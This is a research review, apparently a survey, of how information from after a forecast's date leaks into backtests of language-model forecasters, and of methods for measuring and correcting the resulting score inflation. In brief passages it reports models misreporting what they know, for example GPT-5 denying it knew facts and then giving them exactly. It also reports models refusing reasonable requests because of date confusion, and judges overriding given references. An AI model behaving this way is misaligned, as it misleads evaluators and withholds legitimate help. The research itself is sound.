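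An evaluator can add a second filter that reads each page and discards any that mention later events. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, used a language model for this after applying the search engine Brave's date filter. Another model then checked the 2,272 results that had passed Brave's filter and judged 341 of them to be leaks. The second filter caught 320 of these but also discarded 577 clean results, about 30% of all the clean ones. The remaining 21 leaks were only 1.5% of the results the forecasting system saw, but they affected 14 of the 76 questions for which it searched the web. *OracleProto* (2026), which describes another forecasting test, reports a similar leak rate of 1.37% after filtering, and human reviewers confirmed every leak it counted.

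Paleka and colleagues also object that filters of this kind can make the system under test look more capable than it would have been at the time. Suppose an article predicted that a merger would go through, and the newspaper later added that it had collapsed. The original article might have misled a forecaster who read it before the update. The filter discards the whole article because of the update, so the system is never exposed to the misleading prediction.

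### Old pages chosen with later knowledge

A search can leak information even if every page it returns is old and unchanged. Google ranks pages from 2022 with today's software, which may favor pages that only became important later. Paleka and colleagues, who credit the idea to the writer Gwern Branwen, collected examples. A search for "wuhan" restricted to dates before December 2018 prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became famous during the COVID-19 pandemic. A search for "October 7" before 2022 returned articles about conflict in the Middle East, although the Hamas attack on Israel that made the date famous happened in 2023. For comparison, they searched for "June 18", the date of the Battle of Waterloo, and the results did not mention the battle.

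The order of results can be strong evidence in itself. Another of their searches, for "Yamal" in the first half of 2022, returned a fan discussion of the footballer Lamine Yamal among the top five results. He was 14 and almost unknown outside a forum for Barcelona supporters. Suppose that a young player has a 1% chance of becoming a star, and that today's search engine puts an old discussion in the top five for 60% of those who did and 2% of those who didn't. Seeing such a discussion there should raise the estimate to

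(0.01 × 0.6) / (0.01 × 0.6 + 0.99 × 0.02) ≈ 23%.

Filters that examine the pages can't catch this leak, because each page is fine on its own. The leak is also hard to prove, since nobody has a record of what Google would have returned for "wuhan" in 2018, and the institute might have ranked high anyway. Paleka and colleagues describe these examples as strong grounds for suspicion rather than proof.

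Later events could leak in through retrieval models, neural networks that rank passages by how closely they match a query. These are usually built on language models that have already learned many facts in training. Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026), in *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, gave eight retrieval models pairs of sentences that were identical except for the answer to the query. All eight tended to score a sentence higher when the underlying language model assigned its answer a higher probability, and the effect generally grew with that model's confidence (the correlations ranged from 0.21 to 0.52). A retrieval model trained after an election might therefore rank old articles higher if they mention the eventual winner. This is still a conjecture, because the study used short artificial sentences and did not test any forecasts.

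The evidence is firmer for search systems that learn from their users. In *A Historical Corpus Is Not a Historical System*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replayed sequences of queries on a fixed collection of documents. The search system used its memory of other queries to adjust its rankings. One version could remember only earlier queries, and the other could also use later ones. Access to later queries raised the share of relevant documents among the top 100 results by 2.6 to 5.2 percentage points. This memory made the search worse than having no memory, but the later queries hid between a third and a half of the harm, so a developer relying on that test could have kept a component that should have been removed. When Zhou and colleagues gave the system simulated clicks on relevant documents, the memory became useful, and later queries exaggerated its benefit by 4.1 to 9.6 points. Most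 of the query sequences were artificial, but the effect also appeared, at 2.7 points, with technical questions in their real order.

To reduce ranking bias, Paleka and colleagues suggest ranking pages with a method that has no knowledge of the world, such as one that only counts matching words, or with a retrieval model from before the as-of date. Either may find much worse pages than a modern search engine, which would make the system being tested look less capable than it was. Counting matching words is also not enough if the search system learns from its users. Zhou and colleagues tried a ranking method based on matching words, and later queries inflated its results about as much as those of the same method combined with a neural retrieval model.

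## Up to what date does a model know the world?

A developer usually publishes one knowledge cutoff for a model, but the model's knowledge does not stop at a single date. The training data contains less about the last months before the cutoff because people keep writing about an event for years, and most of the text about those months does not exist yet when the developer collects the data. A model can also have information from after the cutoff. Paleka and colleagues point out that a cutoff may apply only to pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, while later stages use newer material such as users' ratings of answers. System prompts can add recent facts too, as the notice about export controls in Claude Opus 5's prompt did.

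Paleka and colleagues also describe a model whose weights may contain information from after its stated cutoff. OpenAI gave October 2023 as the cutoff for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The researchers asked this model when President Biden met President Xi of China in 2023, and it answered that there was no public record of a specific meeting. After they added a line to the system prompt giving the cutoff as November 2023, it correctly answered that the two had met in San Francisco on November 15. The meeting was announced only on November 8. But the press had discussed a possible visit in October, so the model could have guessed the most likely date, and Paleka and colleagues do not count the case as confirmed leakage. Still, the model gave the correct date after a one-line change to the prompt, so a model's first answer is weak evidence that it lacks the information.

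### The release date as a safe limit

The release date is a safer limit, because a released model's weights cannot contain text written later. This assumes that the developer does not change the weights after release. Anyone can check this for a model with public weights. For a model that runs only on the developer's servers, users depend on the developer to give changed weights a new version name. Paleka and colleagues say the vast majority of developers do this. A system prompt can still add later facts, so the evaluator needs to see it or write it.

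Starting from a model's release date instead of its training cutoff leaves fewer questions to test it on. In early December 2026, an evaluator who trusts Claude Fable 5.1's June cutoff has about five months of questions, while one who starts from its release on September 1 has about three. With the later start, the evaluator can't test forecasts more than about three months ahead, and skill at short-range forecasting may not carry over to longer ranges. Many of the questions are also useless. On Manifold, where users can ask about anything, Paleka and colleagues found questions such as "Will I lift weights today?" The usable period is shrinking as developers release models sooner after the cutoff and replace them faster, and it would disappear if a developer updated a model's weights continuously.

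Some developers publish no cutoff, so the release date is the only limit on how recent a model's training data can be. *BlindToChange* (2026), which tests whether AI agents notice that facts have changed, lists developer-reported cutoffs for eight models. Developers reported none for four of them, and the other cutoffs ranged from December 2024 to January 2026. The study filled the gaps with January 2026, the latest date on the list. This was harmless because the study used the date only to tell the models to search for anything newer, and every event in the test came after it. In a backtest, the date would be a guess, since a model with no reported cutoff might have newer training data than any of the others. Published dates can also conflict. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) found two cutoffs for AI21's Jamba Large 1.7, March 2024 and August 22, 2024.

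### Estimating the cutoff from behavior

Researchers can also estimate a cutoff from a model's behavior. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) defines a model's effective cutoff for a source, such as Wikipedia, as the date of the version that the model matches best. The researchers collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages from 2016 to 2023 and found the month with the lowest perplexity for each model, meaning the month whose text the model predicted best. For RedPajama, an open model whose training data included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, that month was in mid-2019. Over 80% of the Wikipedia documents in its training data were versions from before 2023, because new crawls of the web pick up many old pages and the software that removes duplicates had missed copies with small differences.

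An effective cutoff of this kind helps someone who wants tax advice judge how stale the answer may be, but it doesn't protect a backtest against leakage. A backtest needs the date of the latest material in the model's training data. RedPajama's training data contained pages from March 2023, so a backtest on events in 2021 could leak even though the model's effective cutoff was 2019.

A newer method estimates the end of the training data from grammar. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, gave models the start of a sentence, such as "In 1960 there", and varied the year. Their estimate is the first year for which the model was more likely to continue with a present or future verb than with "was" or "were". Across 13 models that had only been pretrained, the estimate was off by about 10 months on average, compared with 2.71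 years for the method of Cheng and colleagues. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older method, which is meant to date a model's knowledge of Wikipedia, not the end of all its training data. An error of 10 months is still too large for choosing backtest questions.

Both methods need the probabilities that a model assigns to words, which developers of closed models often withhold. The method used by Pęzik and colleagues needs only a model's answers. They asked models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, had another model score the answers from 0 to 2, and used a statistical procedure to find the dates at which the scores dropped. The table compares these dates with the developers' cutoffs and with the cutoffs the models gave when asked.

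| Model | Developer's cutoff | Model's own answer | Dates at which scores dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 |

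Claude Sonnet 4's average score fell from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and to 0.05 in December 2024. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that its main training data may have ended in early 2023 and that the developer then added a smaller amount of later text. But in their results, the scores of at least 13 models from nine developers fell in February 2023, so the cause may be something the models have in common, such as shared web data or a change in the difficulty of the questions.

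All three dates agree for GPT-4o, but the model refused to answer 99% of the questions about events after October 2023, and a model may refuse questions it could answer. The drop may show only the date after which the developer trained the model to decline, which is why the question about Biden and Xi needed a changed prompt.

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, used multiple-choice questions to rule out refusals. The questions cover 2,226 facts about the US economy from 1999 to 2026, including share prices, inflation figures and interest-rate decisions. They counted only answers that a model could not get right by repeating the previous month's figure, and they adjusted for interest rates usually staying the same. GPT-5's knowledge ended in the third quarter of 2024, in line with OpenAI's stated cutoff. Llama-3.3-70B's ended in the second quarter of 2021,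 more than two years before the model's last drop on news questions. An evaluator who used the 2021 date as the cutoff for a test on news would include two years of events that the model knew about.

These boundaries also depend on a threshold. Qian and colleagues place the boundary where a model's accuracy falls below the midpoint between its 2015–2020 level and chance (about 27%). If the earlier level was 80%, the midpoint is about 54%. A model that scored 50% would be past the boundary but would still answer nearly a third of the questions correctly without guessing. They recommend leaving a margin and warn against treating their test as proof that a period is free of leaks.

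*FutureBench* (2026) relies less on dates. It asks each model every question without supplying any documents and records which ones the model gets right. This works for questions of fact, but in forecasting a right answer could come from memory or from a good forecast, and the check does not show which.

### What models report about their own dates

Asking a model for its cutoff is the easiest way to find it, but one of the least reliable. Of the 23 models listed by Pęzik and colleagues that had a developer-stated cutoff, 17 gave an earlier date than the developer when asked, and none gave a later one. Models also misreport whether they know individual facts. GPT-5 gave the right answer for 76% of the facts that Qian and colleagues counted, but it claimed to know only 38% of the full set. Within the period its knowledge covered, it was right on 75% of the facts it claimed not to know. For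 example, it claimed not to know Intel's closing share price for January 2021, then gave the exact price, $55.51, as a guess. An evaluator who kept only the questions a model claimed it couldn't answer would therefore keep many that it could answer from memory.

A model also has no clock, so unless the date is in its prompt or it can look it up, it has to infer the date from its training. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions place the current year within a year of the end of their later training data. People may still be using a model long after that, when the date on a genuine report of a recent event can look to the model like a future date. The model may then treat the report as mistaken or made up. Van Adrichem and colleagues cite 2025 reports by the programmer Simon Willison and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy of models refusing reasonable requests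 because of this confusion about the date.

Putting the date in the prompt only partly helps. In one small model that van Adrichem and colleagues had trained to use such a prompt, stating a year changed the answer to "what year is it?" in 94.6% of cases but changed the year implied by the model's verbs in only 1.7%. Among the larger models, the best result for verbs was 53.3%. The study does not show that this mismatch leads to bad decisions.

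*ViAdminShift* (2026) tests something closer to ordinary use. It asked 16 models about places that were merged into others when Vietnam redrew its administrative map in 2025. With no date in the prompt, 12 of the models gave only the old answer 89–100% of the time. The other four, which included Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, did so 6–70% of the time, and 0–38% of the time when the prompt gave a date after the reform. Most models that knew about the reform still gave the old answer when the question didn't mention it. An evaluator looking for leakage should therefore ask both with and without naming the event, because the plain question will miss knowledge that the other would bring out.

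### Judges and answer keys that are out of date

Many evaluators use a second language model as a judge, and if its training data ends before an event, it may mark a true statement about that event as fabricated. Supplying the correct answer should prevent this, but judges do not always follow it. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave 13 judge models a reference answer and asked whether another answer matched it. For some questions, they replaced the true reference with a false one. On FreshQA, a set of questions that includes changing facts, random replacements of the same type reduced GPT-4o's accuracy from 97.1% to 64.3%, while plausible replacements reduced it from 98.0% to 89.6%. The judges often rejected answers that matched the reference they were given. This problem almost disappeared when the new reference agreed with the judge's own beliefs.

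This is indirect evidence about outdated judges, because the references were deliberately false. But a true recent fact can contradict a judge's training data just as a false one does. A newly elected prime minister is more like a plausible replacement than a random one, so the smaller drop is probably the better guide. GPT-5 did much better, losing 2.5 points with random replacements and 0.3 with plausible ones. *Task Matters* (2025) also found that GPT-4o tends to favour its own knowledge when judging, and suggests that stronger models could be worse. But its evidence for this does not come from grading, and GPT-5's results as a judge suggest the opposite.

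An outdated judge can also pass a wrong answer. Pęzik and colleagues give the example of a question about when the boxer George Foreman died (March 21, 2025). A model that says he is still alive might get a high score because the answer seems reasonable. Their own judge was a DeepSeek model whose knowledge, by their measurements, ended in July 2024.

Sometimes the answer key is out of date rather than the model. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, checked five popular sets of factual questions against the web in July 2025. Among questions whose answers change over time, between 24% and 64% of the official answers were out of date. One key still gave China as the most populous country, although India had overtaken it. On 17–24% of these questions, GPT-4o-mini gave the up-to-date answer but was marked wrong. Some of these mismatches are probably errors in the researchers'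 search system, which was right about 90% of the time in a manual check.

Updating the answer key creates the opposite problem. A model whose training data ended before India overtook China in population will answer "China", which was correct when the data ended but is wrong by the new key. If the model had a search tool and the question asked for the current answer, it should have searched. If it had no search tool, the error reflects the age of its training data and is little evidence of how well it reasons.

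### Medical knowledge for a particular year

Judging a past medical decision requires knowing what doctors recommended at the time. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested models on this with 721 multiple-choice questions, based on differences between successive versions of clinical guidelines from the same organizations. Each question offered a current recommendation, an outdated one, two wrong but plausible options and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.7% of the time and the outdated one 15.1%. Accuracy declined gradually for newer guidelines, with no sharp drop at a model's cutoff. The paper suggests that newer guidelines appear less often in training data because other documents have had less time to cite them.

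When the question named the year of an earlier guideline, the models were 25–54% as accurate as they were on the current one. Search tools raised GPT-5's accuracy on these older recommendations from 37.7% to 51.9% at best, and GPT-4.1's from 27.4% to 30.9%. In one failure, the search found the right guideline but the model still answered wrongly, which the researchers attribute to conflicting documents among the results.

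Guan and colleagues also asked five models whether the guideline in force in each year from 2000 to 2026 supported a given statement. Correct answers would switch from the old recommendation to the new one in the year the guideline changed. GPT-5's answers did so for 3.6% of the 55 pairs of guidelines tested and were inconsistent for 78%. The sample is small, but none of the other four models did better. A judge model with this weakness could fault a doctor for not following advice that didn't exist yet.

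*Do Knowledge Cutoffs Drive Clinical Accuracy and User Trust?* (2026) found a sharp change at the cutoff instead. Its 363 questions cover advice that changed between the August 2021 and June 2023 versions of one COVID-19 guideline. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama-3.3-70B, whose assumed cutoffs fall after the newer version, scored over 90%, and two models with earlier cutoffs did worse. Those two were also weaker in general, so dates may not explain the whole gap. The results probably also differ because COVID-19 advice attracted far more discussion than most guidelines, so the training data would have included plenty of text about even the newest version. Llama-3.3-70B did well on this advice from June 2023, although its knowledge of financial figures ended in mid-2021.

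### Which dates to record

An evaluator should record enough dates for someone else to check whether later information could have reached the model or the judge. The table gives an example for an imaginary backtest.

| What to record | Example | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version and its release date | September 1, 2026 | Sets the latest possible date for anything in the weights |
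| Developer's cutoff and the training stage it covers | June 2026, pretraining only | Shows where newer text may have entered |
| Measured end of knowledge, with subject and method | March 2026, company news, multiple choice | Shows where coverage thins out on this subject |
| Full system prompt | Gives September 10, 2026 as today's date and no recent facts | Reveals later facts and the date the model was given |
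| As-of date and resolution date of each question | September 10 and November 20, 2026 | Shows whether the answer came after the release date |
| Date of the test | December 5, 2026 | Shows which outcomes and web pages already existed |
| Judge's version and cutoff | January 2026 | Identifies events that the judge may not know about |
| Period in which each reference answer was correct | From November 20, 2026 | Keeps the key from going out of date unnoticed |

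Evaluators who estimate leakage by comparing scores before and after a cutoff need the same record. Recording the version carefully is especially important when a model runs on someone else's servers. Qian and colleagues excluded one model from their study because they could not verify which model the service was running. They recommend measuring again where a model's knowledge ends whenever the model changes.

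## How much does leakage inflate a score, and can the score be corrected?

Evaluators usually check for leakage by comparing a model's scores on questions that resolved before its knowledge cutoff with its scores on later ones. If the model did much better on the earlier questions, they conclude that it remembered some of the answers. Zhang and Stadie (2026) show in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that this check cannot distinguish leakage from legitimate knowledge. They then work out what an evaluator would need in order to measure how much leakage inflated the score.

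### A check that clean models fail

Zhang and Stadie tried the check on five leading models, using questions whose answers the models could not have memorized. The questions came from ForecastBench, a forecasting benchmark that draws on prediction markets. For each model, they kept only questions that resolved at least 30 days after its documented training cutoff, which left 332 to 767 questions per model. They scored each forecast by how much its Brier score improved on the crowd forecast's, so a positive number means that the model beat the crowd. They then split each model's questions at the median resolution date and compared the two halves, just as the usual check compares questions from before and after a cutoff. Four of the five models did significantly better on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061. The usual check would have flagged all four for remembering outcomes, even though the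 outcomes came after their training data ended.

Zhang and Stadie attribute the decline in scores after a model's training cutoff to recency, meaning how current the model's information is. Consider a model trained on text up to June 2026. Its training data may include the result of an election held that May, which would be leakage in a backtest. The data cannot include the result of a July election, but it does include the candidates and the latest polls, which are a legitimate advantage. By the following spring, those polls are stale. The evaluator wants to measure the model's skill, which is how well it turns the information it has into a probability. Even if the May result were not in the training data, the model's scores would get worse from May to July to spring, so a decline after the cutoff could come from leakage, recency or both.

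The fifth model, MiniMax-M3, passed with a gap of only 0.017. Its cutoff was in January 2026, so its questions covered less than five months. When Zhang and Stadie restricted all five models to those months, every gap was 0.017 or less and none was significant. GPT-5.5's fell from 0.061 to 0.008. The gap therefore depended more on the length of the period than on the model. This does not prove that recency was the cause, because the mix of questions or the quality of the crowd forecasts could also have changed over the longer periods, but the check's result was wrong in either case.

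A model can also pass the check after seeing the material. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 1,643 questions from mathematics and physics papers posted over 26 months, then gave them to eight models. Accuracy was about 2 percentage points higher for papers posted after the models' cutoffs, the opposite of what leakage should produce. But when the researchers asked models to fill in words missing from abstracts, accuracy fell after the cutoff, by 3.5 to 5.3 points for one collection of papers and by 0.7 to 2.3 points for another. The models had apparently learned something from the papers that the model-written questions did not reveal. Rewriting problems from the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench also removed a clear decline in accuracy after the cutoff.

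### Why forecasts and outcomes are not enough

Zhang and Stadie prove that no analysis of the backtest alone can solve this problem. Let *m* be the model's average Brier score on questions that resolved before its cutoff. Its honest score, *m*₀, is what it would have scored on the same questions using only legitimate information. The inflation is *m*₀ − *m*. For questions that resolve after the cutoff, there are no known outcomes to leak, so the honest and measured scores are the same. For questions that resolved before the cutoff, the evaluator can observe only *m*.

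Suppose that *m* is 0.15. The honest score might also be 0.15, with nothing leaked and the good result due to skill and recency. Or it might be 0.25, with leakage responsible for an improvement of 0.10. The forecasts, outcomes, dates and crowd forecasts are identical in the two cases. The same is true of every honest score of the form

*m*₀ = *m* + *t*(1 − *m*), with *t* anywhere from 0 to 1.

The inflation is then *t*(1 − *m*), which can be anything from 0 to 0.85 in this example. Adding questions makes the estimate of 0.15 more precise but does not narrow this range.

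The range is so wide because the proof assumes almost nothing about the honest score. It even allows an honest score of 1, which a model could get only by being certain and wrong every time. If an evaluator assumes that the model would have done no worse than answering 50% to everything, the honest score is at most 0.25 and the inflation at most 0.10. But that assumption comes from outside the backtest, and a range of 0.10 is still too wide for comparing models whose scores differ by a few hundredths.

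Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, had already proved a related result about individual forecasts. They ask what a model would have answered if its training had stopped at the as-of date. Their proof describes two possible worlds in which the real model is the same and gives the same answer. In one, the model with shorter training would have predicted growth, and in the other a recession. No prompt, including an instruction to ignore later events, can therefore reveal which world is the actual one. A correct forecast could come from memory or skill, and even a wrong one does not show that the model forecast without later information, since it may be imitating what people believed at the time. The proof does not show that the two worlds are equally likely.

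Lopez-Lira and colleagues also tested GPT-4o's memory by asking it for the US unemployment rate in particular months. Its average error was 0.03 percentage points before its October 2023 cutoff and 0.26 afterwards. For daily closing values of the S&P 500 share index, the average error rose from 0.6% to 17%. Such tests show only the minimum that a model remembers. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2025) offers a statistical test for whether a forecast's apparent accuracy depends on memorization, but the test does not remove the problem.

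Some researchers report results on questions from before the cutoff and add a small sample of later questions as a check. Lopez-Lira and colleagues show why similar accuracy on the two sets gives little reassurance. If a model is right 60% of the time on 50 later questions, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, and the test would reliably detect only a gap of nearly 20 points. With 400 later questions, it could detect a gap of about 7 points. They argue that if the later sample is large enough to be informative, it should be the main result.

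### Events that nobody could have predicted

For some events, we know what a model would score without leakage. Nobody can predict a fair coin toss, so a model that consistently gets the results of past tosses right must have information about how they landed. Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, use this idea to test for leakage. They divide an outcome into the part that the information set predicts and an unpredictable remainder. By definition, nothing in the information set is correlated with the remainder, so if a model's forecasts are correlated with it, the model must have used other information.

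In one test, Sarkar and Vafa gave Meta's Llama 2 70B the opening remarks from 1,000 company earnings calls held between September and November 2019. They asked it to predict each company's risks for 2020, considering only information up to the call. "COVID-19", a name that did not exist at the time of the calls, appeared in 6.8% of the answers. A careful analyst could have warned of a pandemic in 2019, so such a warning alone would not prove leakage. But "pandemic" or "disease outbreak" appeared in 8.0% of these answers, compared with 2.2% when the model predicted risks for 2019 from calls held in 2018.

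In another test, they gave the model biographies of the two leading candidates in US House elections from 2014 to 2022 and asked who was more likely to win. Researchers commonly treat very close elections as unpredictable, but the model picked the winner 70–80% of the time in races decided by margins of 0.5% to 2%. We can attribute this to the model's weights only if we are sure that the biographies, which came from the website Ballotpedia, did not reveal who had won.

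If such races are coin tosses, a forecaster without leaked information can't expect a Brier score better than 0.25 on them, and any improvement beyond luck is inflation. The same method can't measure inflation on ordinary questions, because such a forecaster can beat 0.25 on those by an unknown amount. Sarkar and Vafa also stress that a positive result on their tests shows leakage, assuming the event was unpredictable, but a negative result does not rule it out.

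### What half a memory is worth

The size of the inflation depends on how far the leaked information moves each forecast. Zhang and Stadie assume that it pulls the forecast part of the way from the honest probability *h* toward the known outcome *Y*, which is 1 or 0. If *w* is the strength of the pull, from 0 for no effect to 1 for complete recall, the model reports

*P* = (1 − *w*)*h* + *wY*.

Subtracting *Y* from both sides gives *P* − *Y* = (1 − *w*)(*h* − *Y*), so the pull shrinks the error by a factor of 1 − *w*. The Brier score squares the error. If *b*₀ is the honest Brier score on the question, the leaked one is (1 − *w*)²*b*₀, and the inflation is the difference:

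*b*₀ − (1 − *w*)²*b*₀ = *b*₀ × *w* × (2 − *w*).

The table applies this to an event that happened, for which the honest forecast was 0.3.

| Pull (*w*) | Reported forecast | Brier score | Inflation | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.4900 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.3969 | 0.0931 | 19% |
| 0.3 | 0.51 | 0.2401 | 0.2499 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.1225 | 0.3675 | 75% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.4900 | 100% |

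Halving the error cuts the squared error by three quarters, so half the leaked signal gives 75% of the full gain. A forecast of 0.65 does not look like a memorized answer, so an evaluator looking for suspiciously confident forecasts would miss it.

The other factor is how wrong the honest forecast was. If it had been 0.9, the honest Brier score would have been 0.01, and even complete recall could have improved it by only 0.01. The proportion of questions that leaked is therefore a poor guide to how much the score is inflated. If 10 questions in a test of 100 leaked with a pull of 0.5, the average score would improve by about 0.037 if the honest forecasts for those 10 all gave the actual outcome a probability of 0.3, and by less than 0.001 if they all gave it 0.9. By this formula, leakage helps most with surprises that the press covered heavily, because the honest forecast was poor and the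 model had many chances to learn the outcome.

The formula leaves out leaked information that misleads, such as a confident report that later proved false. It also applies only to squared errors. On a test that counts correct answers, a model that recalls the solution half the time gets half the full gain.

### Looking for a jump at the cutoff

An evaluator can measure inflation using a reference from outside the backtest, such as a known cutoff date. Without leakage, a model's performance should change gradually with the resolution date, since a question that resolves on December 2 is much like one that resolves on November 30. Leakage of outcomes stops at the cutoff, so an abrupt drop in performance there is a sign of leakage. Statisticians call the method for measuring this drop regression discontinuity.

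The evaluator orders the questions by resolution date, estimates the trend in the Brier score on each side of the cutoff, and extends both trends to the cutoff. If the earlier trend gives 0.13 there and the later trend gives 0.18, leakage improved the scores just before the cutoff by 0.05. Recency affects the slopes but should not cause a jump at the cutoff. A simpler version compares average scores over, say, 90 days on each side. The difference between those averages can partly reflect recency, so Zhang and Stadie subtract the corresponding change in reference models' scores when they use this version.

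The method assumes that nothing else changes abruptly at the cutoff and that the evaluator has the right date. A developer that adds newer text in a later stage of training may create several smaller jumps. The jump is also smaller if the training data contains little about the last weeks before the cutoff. Events that were practically settled before the cutoff but resolved soon after it shrink the jump too, because the model also forecasts those well. The jump can therefore be small even when there is much more leakage among older questions.

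The result also applies only near the cutoff. To correct the score of a whole backtest, the evaluator must extend the trend after the cutoff back over the earlier period and assume that its shape is right. When Zhang and Stadie tried this with coding problems, the implied correction for one version of GPT-4o ranged from −0.105 to +0.172, depending on the curve and the period they used. They therefore report only the jump at the cutoff.

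The method misses some information that came out after the as-of date. Suppose a question's as-of date is November 1, the model's cutoff is December 1, and the answer becomes known on December 20. The model may have read a month of news that no forecaster had on November 1. Zhang and Stadie count leakage only on questions that resolved before the cutoff, so they would treat this advantage as recency and leave it in the score.

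### Comparing with a clean model

The other reference is a second, clean model whose training cutoff is earlier than every question in the test, so any change in its score over time must come from something other than leakage. If the tested model's score would have changed by the same amount without leakage, the difference between the two models' changes is inflation. This method is called difference-in-differences, and the table illustrates it with invented Brier scores.

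| | Before the tested model's cutoff | After it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested model | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Clean model | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.03 |

The inflation is 0.08 − 0.03 = 0.05. The evaluator adds this to the tested model's earlier score of 0.12 to get a corrected score of 0.17. The clean model can be worse overall, because the correction uses only the change in each model's score between the two periods. The evaluator also has to weight the questions so that both periods have the same mix.

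The calculation depends on the assumption that, without leakage, the two models' scores would have changed equally. But the clean model may benefit less from recency, because it needs an old cutoff and so all the questions are already far from the end of its knowledge, while the tested model's knowledge is most current just before its own cutoff. If the clean model's score had not changed at all, the calculation would have given an inflation of 0.08 and counted 0.03 of real benefit from recency as leakage.

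Zhang and Stadie call this the weak-control trap, and they produced it deliberately. With GPT-5 as the clean model, their estimate for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B was +0.020. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, whose cutoff was in September 2021, it rose to +0.055, although neither figure was statistically distinguishable from zero. On coding problems, using GPT-4-0613 as the clean model gave estimates of +0.145 to +0.168 for versions of GPT-4o, but its performance over time correlated only weakly with theirs (0.36 to 0.39). Conversely, a clean model that benefits more from recency than the tested model will hide leakage.

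To guard against these errors, Zhang and Stadie chose GPT-5 before looking at any results, because its forecasts matched Qwen3.5's most closely on questions that were free of leakage for every model. An evaluator can also check whether the two models' scores move in parallel after both cutoffs, and whether the method wrongly finds leakage at a made-up cutoff. These checks can reveal a bad comparison, but passing them doesn't prove that the comparison is sound, because no one can observe how the tested model would have scored without leakage on questions from before its cutoff.

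A third method looks for leakage without measuring how much there is. It asks each question in several wordings and averages the forecasts. If leaked answers have pulled these averages only part of the way toward the true outcome, low forecasts will tend to be too high and high ones too low. Overconfidence produces the opposite pattern, so the evaluator has to correct for it first. When Zhang and Stadie applied the method to real forecasts, the result depended on how they made that correction, and they do not rely on it.

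### Planting leaks on purpose

To test their methods, Zhang and Stadie created leakage themselves. They further trained two versions of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base on the same 95 million tokens (pieces of text) of filler, mixed with news-style documents about forecasting questions that had resolved before a pretend cutoff in April 2026. One version's documents stated the outcomes. The other's were matching documents with the outcomes removed, so both versions learned about the same subjects. The experiment covered 988 questions, excluding any that the original model already answered correctly with confidence. They randomly assigned each question 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 copies of its document.

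Inflation rose with every increase in the number of copies. For questions with no documents, the two models' Brier scores differed by −0.003, indistinguishable from zero. One copy improved the score by about 0.01, sixteen by about 0.04, and sixty-four by 0.063. The estimated pull *w* rose from 0.24 with one copy to 0.42 with sixty-four.

The formula did less well at predicting which questions would gain most. Zhang and Stadie first sorted the questions into five groups by the clean copy's error. With 64 documents, the gain rose from 0.010 in the easiest group to 0.128 in the hardest, and the formula's predictions fell within the margin of error for three of the five groups. But this sorting favors such a pattern, because the other copy has more room to look better on questions where the clean copy happened to do badly. When they instead sorted the questions into three groups by how uncertain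 the crowd had been beforehand, the gains were 0.068, 0.068 and 0.053. The formula had predicted 0.127 for the most uncertain group, so it overstates the inflation on such questions, probably because the pull is weaker there.

Both the usual check and the jump method detected the planted leakage. The copy given the outcomes showed a jump of 0.052 at the pretend cutoff, compared with 0.012 for the clean copy and −0.014 at a false cutoff 120 days earlier. But the true inflation, measured question by question, averaged only 0.024. Part of the gap arose because 83% of the planted outcomes were "no", so the model learned to lean toward "no" on every question. This barely hurt its scores before the cutoff, where "yes" was rare, but it hurt its later forecasts, where 36% of the answers were "yes". The jump therefore combined the inflation of the earlier scores with the damage to the later ones.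 An evaluator who used 0.052 as the correction would have subtracted more than twice the true inflation.

These models learned the outcomes in a short extra round of training, which may not resemble ordinary pretraining. Zhang and Stadie also reanalyzed the Hubble models, which other researchers had trained from scratch on data containing known numbers of copies of benchmark questions and answers. Sixteen copies raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points, and 256 copies raised it by about 40. Hubble's questions have no dates, so the reanalysis can't show whether recency matters, but it confirms that planted answers also raise scores when they appear in pretraining data.

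### What the methods find in released models

LiveCodeBench provides a test on real models, because its problems have known release dates and contamination of its older problems is documented. Zhang and Stadie compared how often models solved problems released up to 160 days before and after each model's cutoff, and subtracted the corresponding change in models with later cutoffs. GPT-4o's success rate was 9 percentage points higher on problems released before its October 2023 cutoff, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was 9.5 points higher on those released before its April 2024 cutoff. Neither model had a significant gap at the other dates they tried. GPT-4o's result survived an adjustment for difficulty, but Claude's became marginal.

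The method worked less well with newer models. For GPT-5 it gave −11.9 points, which would mean that leakage had made the model much worse. More likely, the comparison models improved more than GPT-5 on later problems, so the assumption of equal changes was wrong.

For forecasting questions, Zhang and Stadie used GPT-5 as the clean comparison for five models from Chinese developers, with July 2025 as the dividing date. The first column of numbers is the gap the usual check would show. The detection limit is the smallest effect the test would detect 80% of the time.

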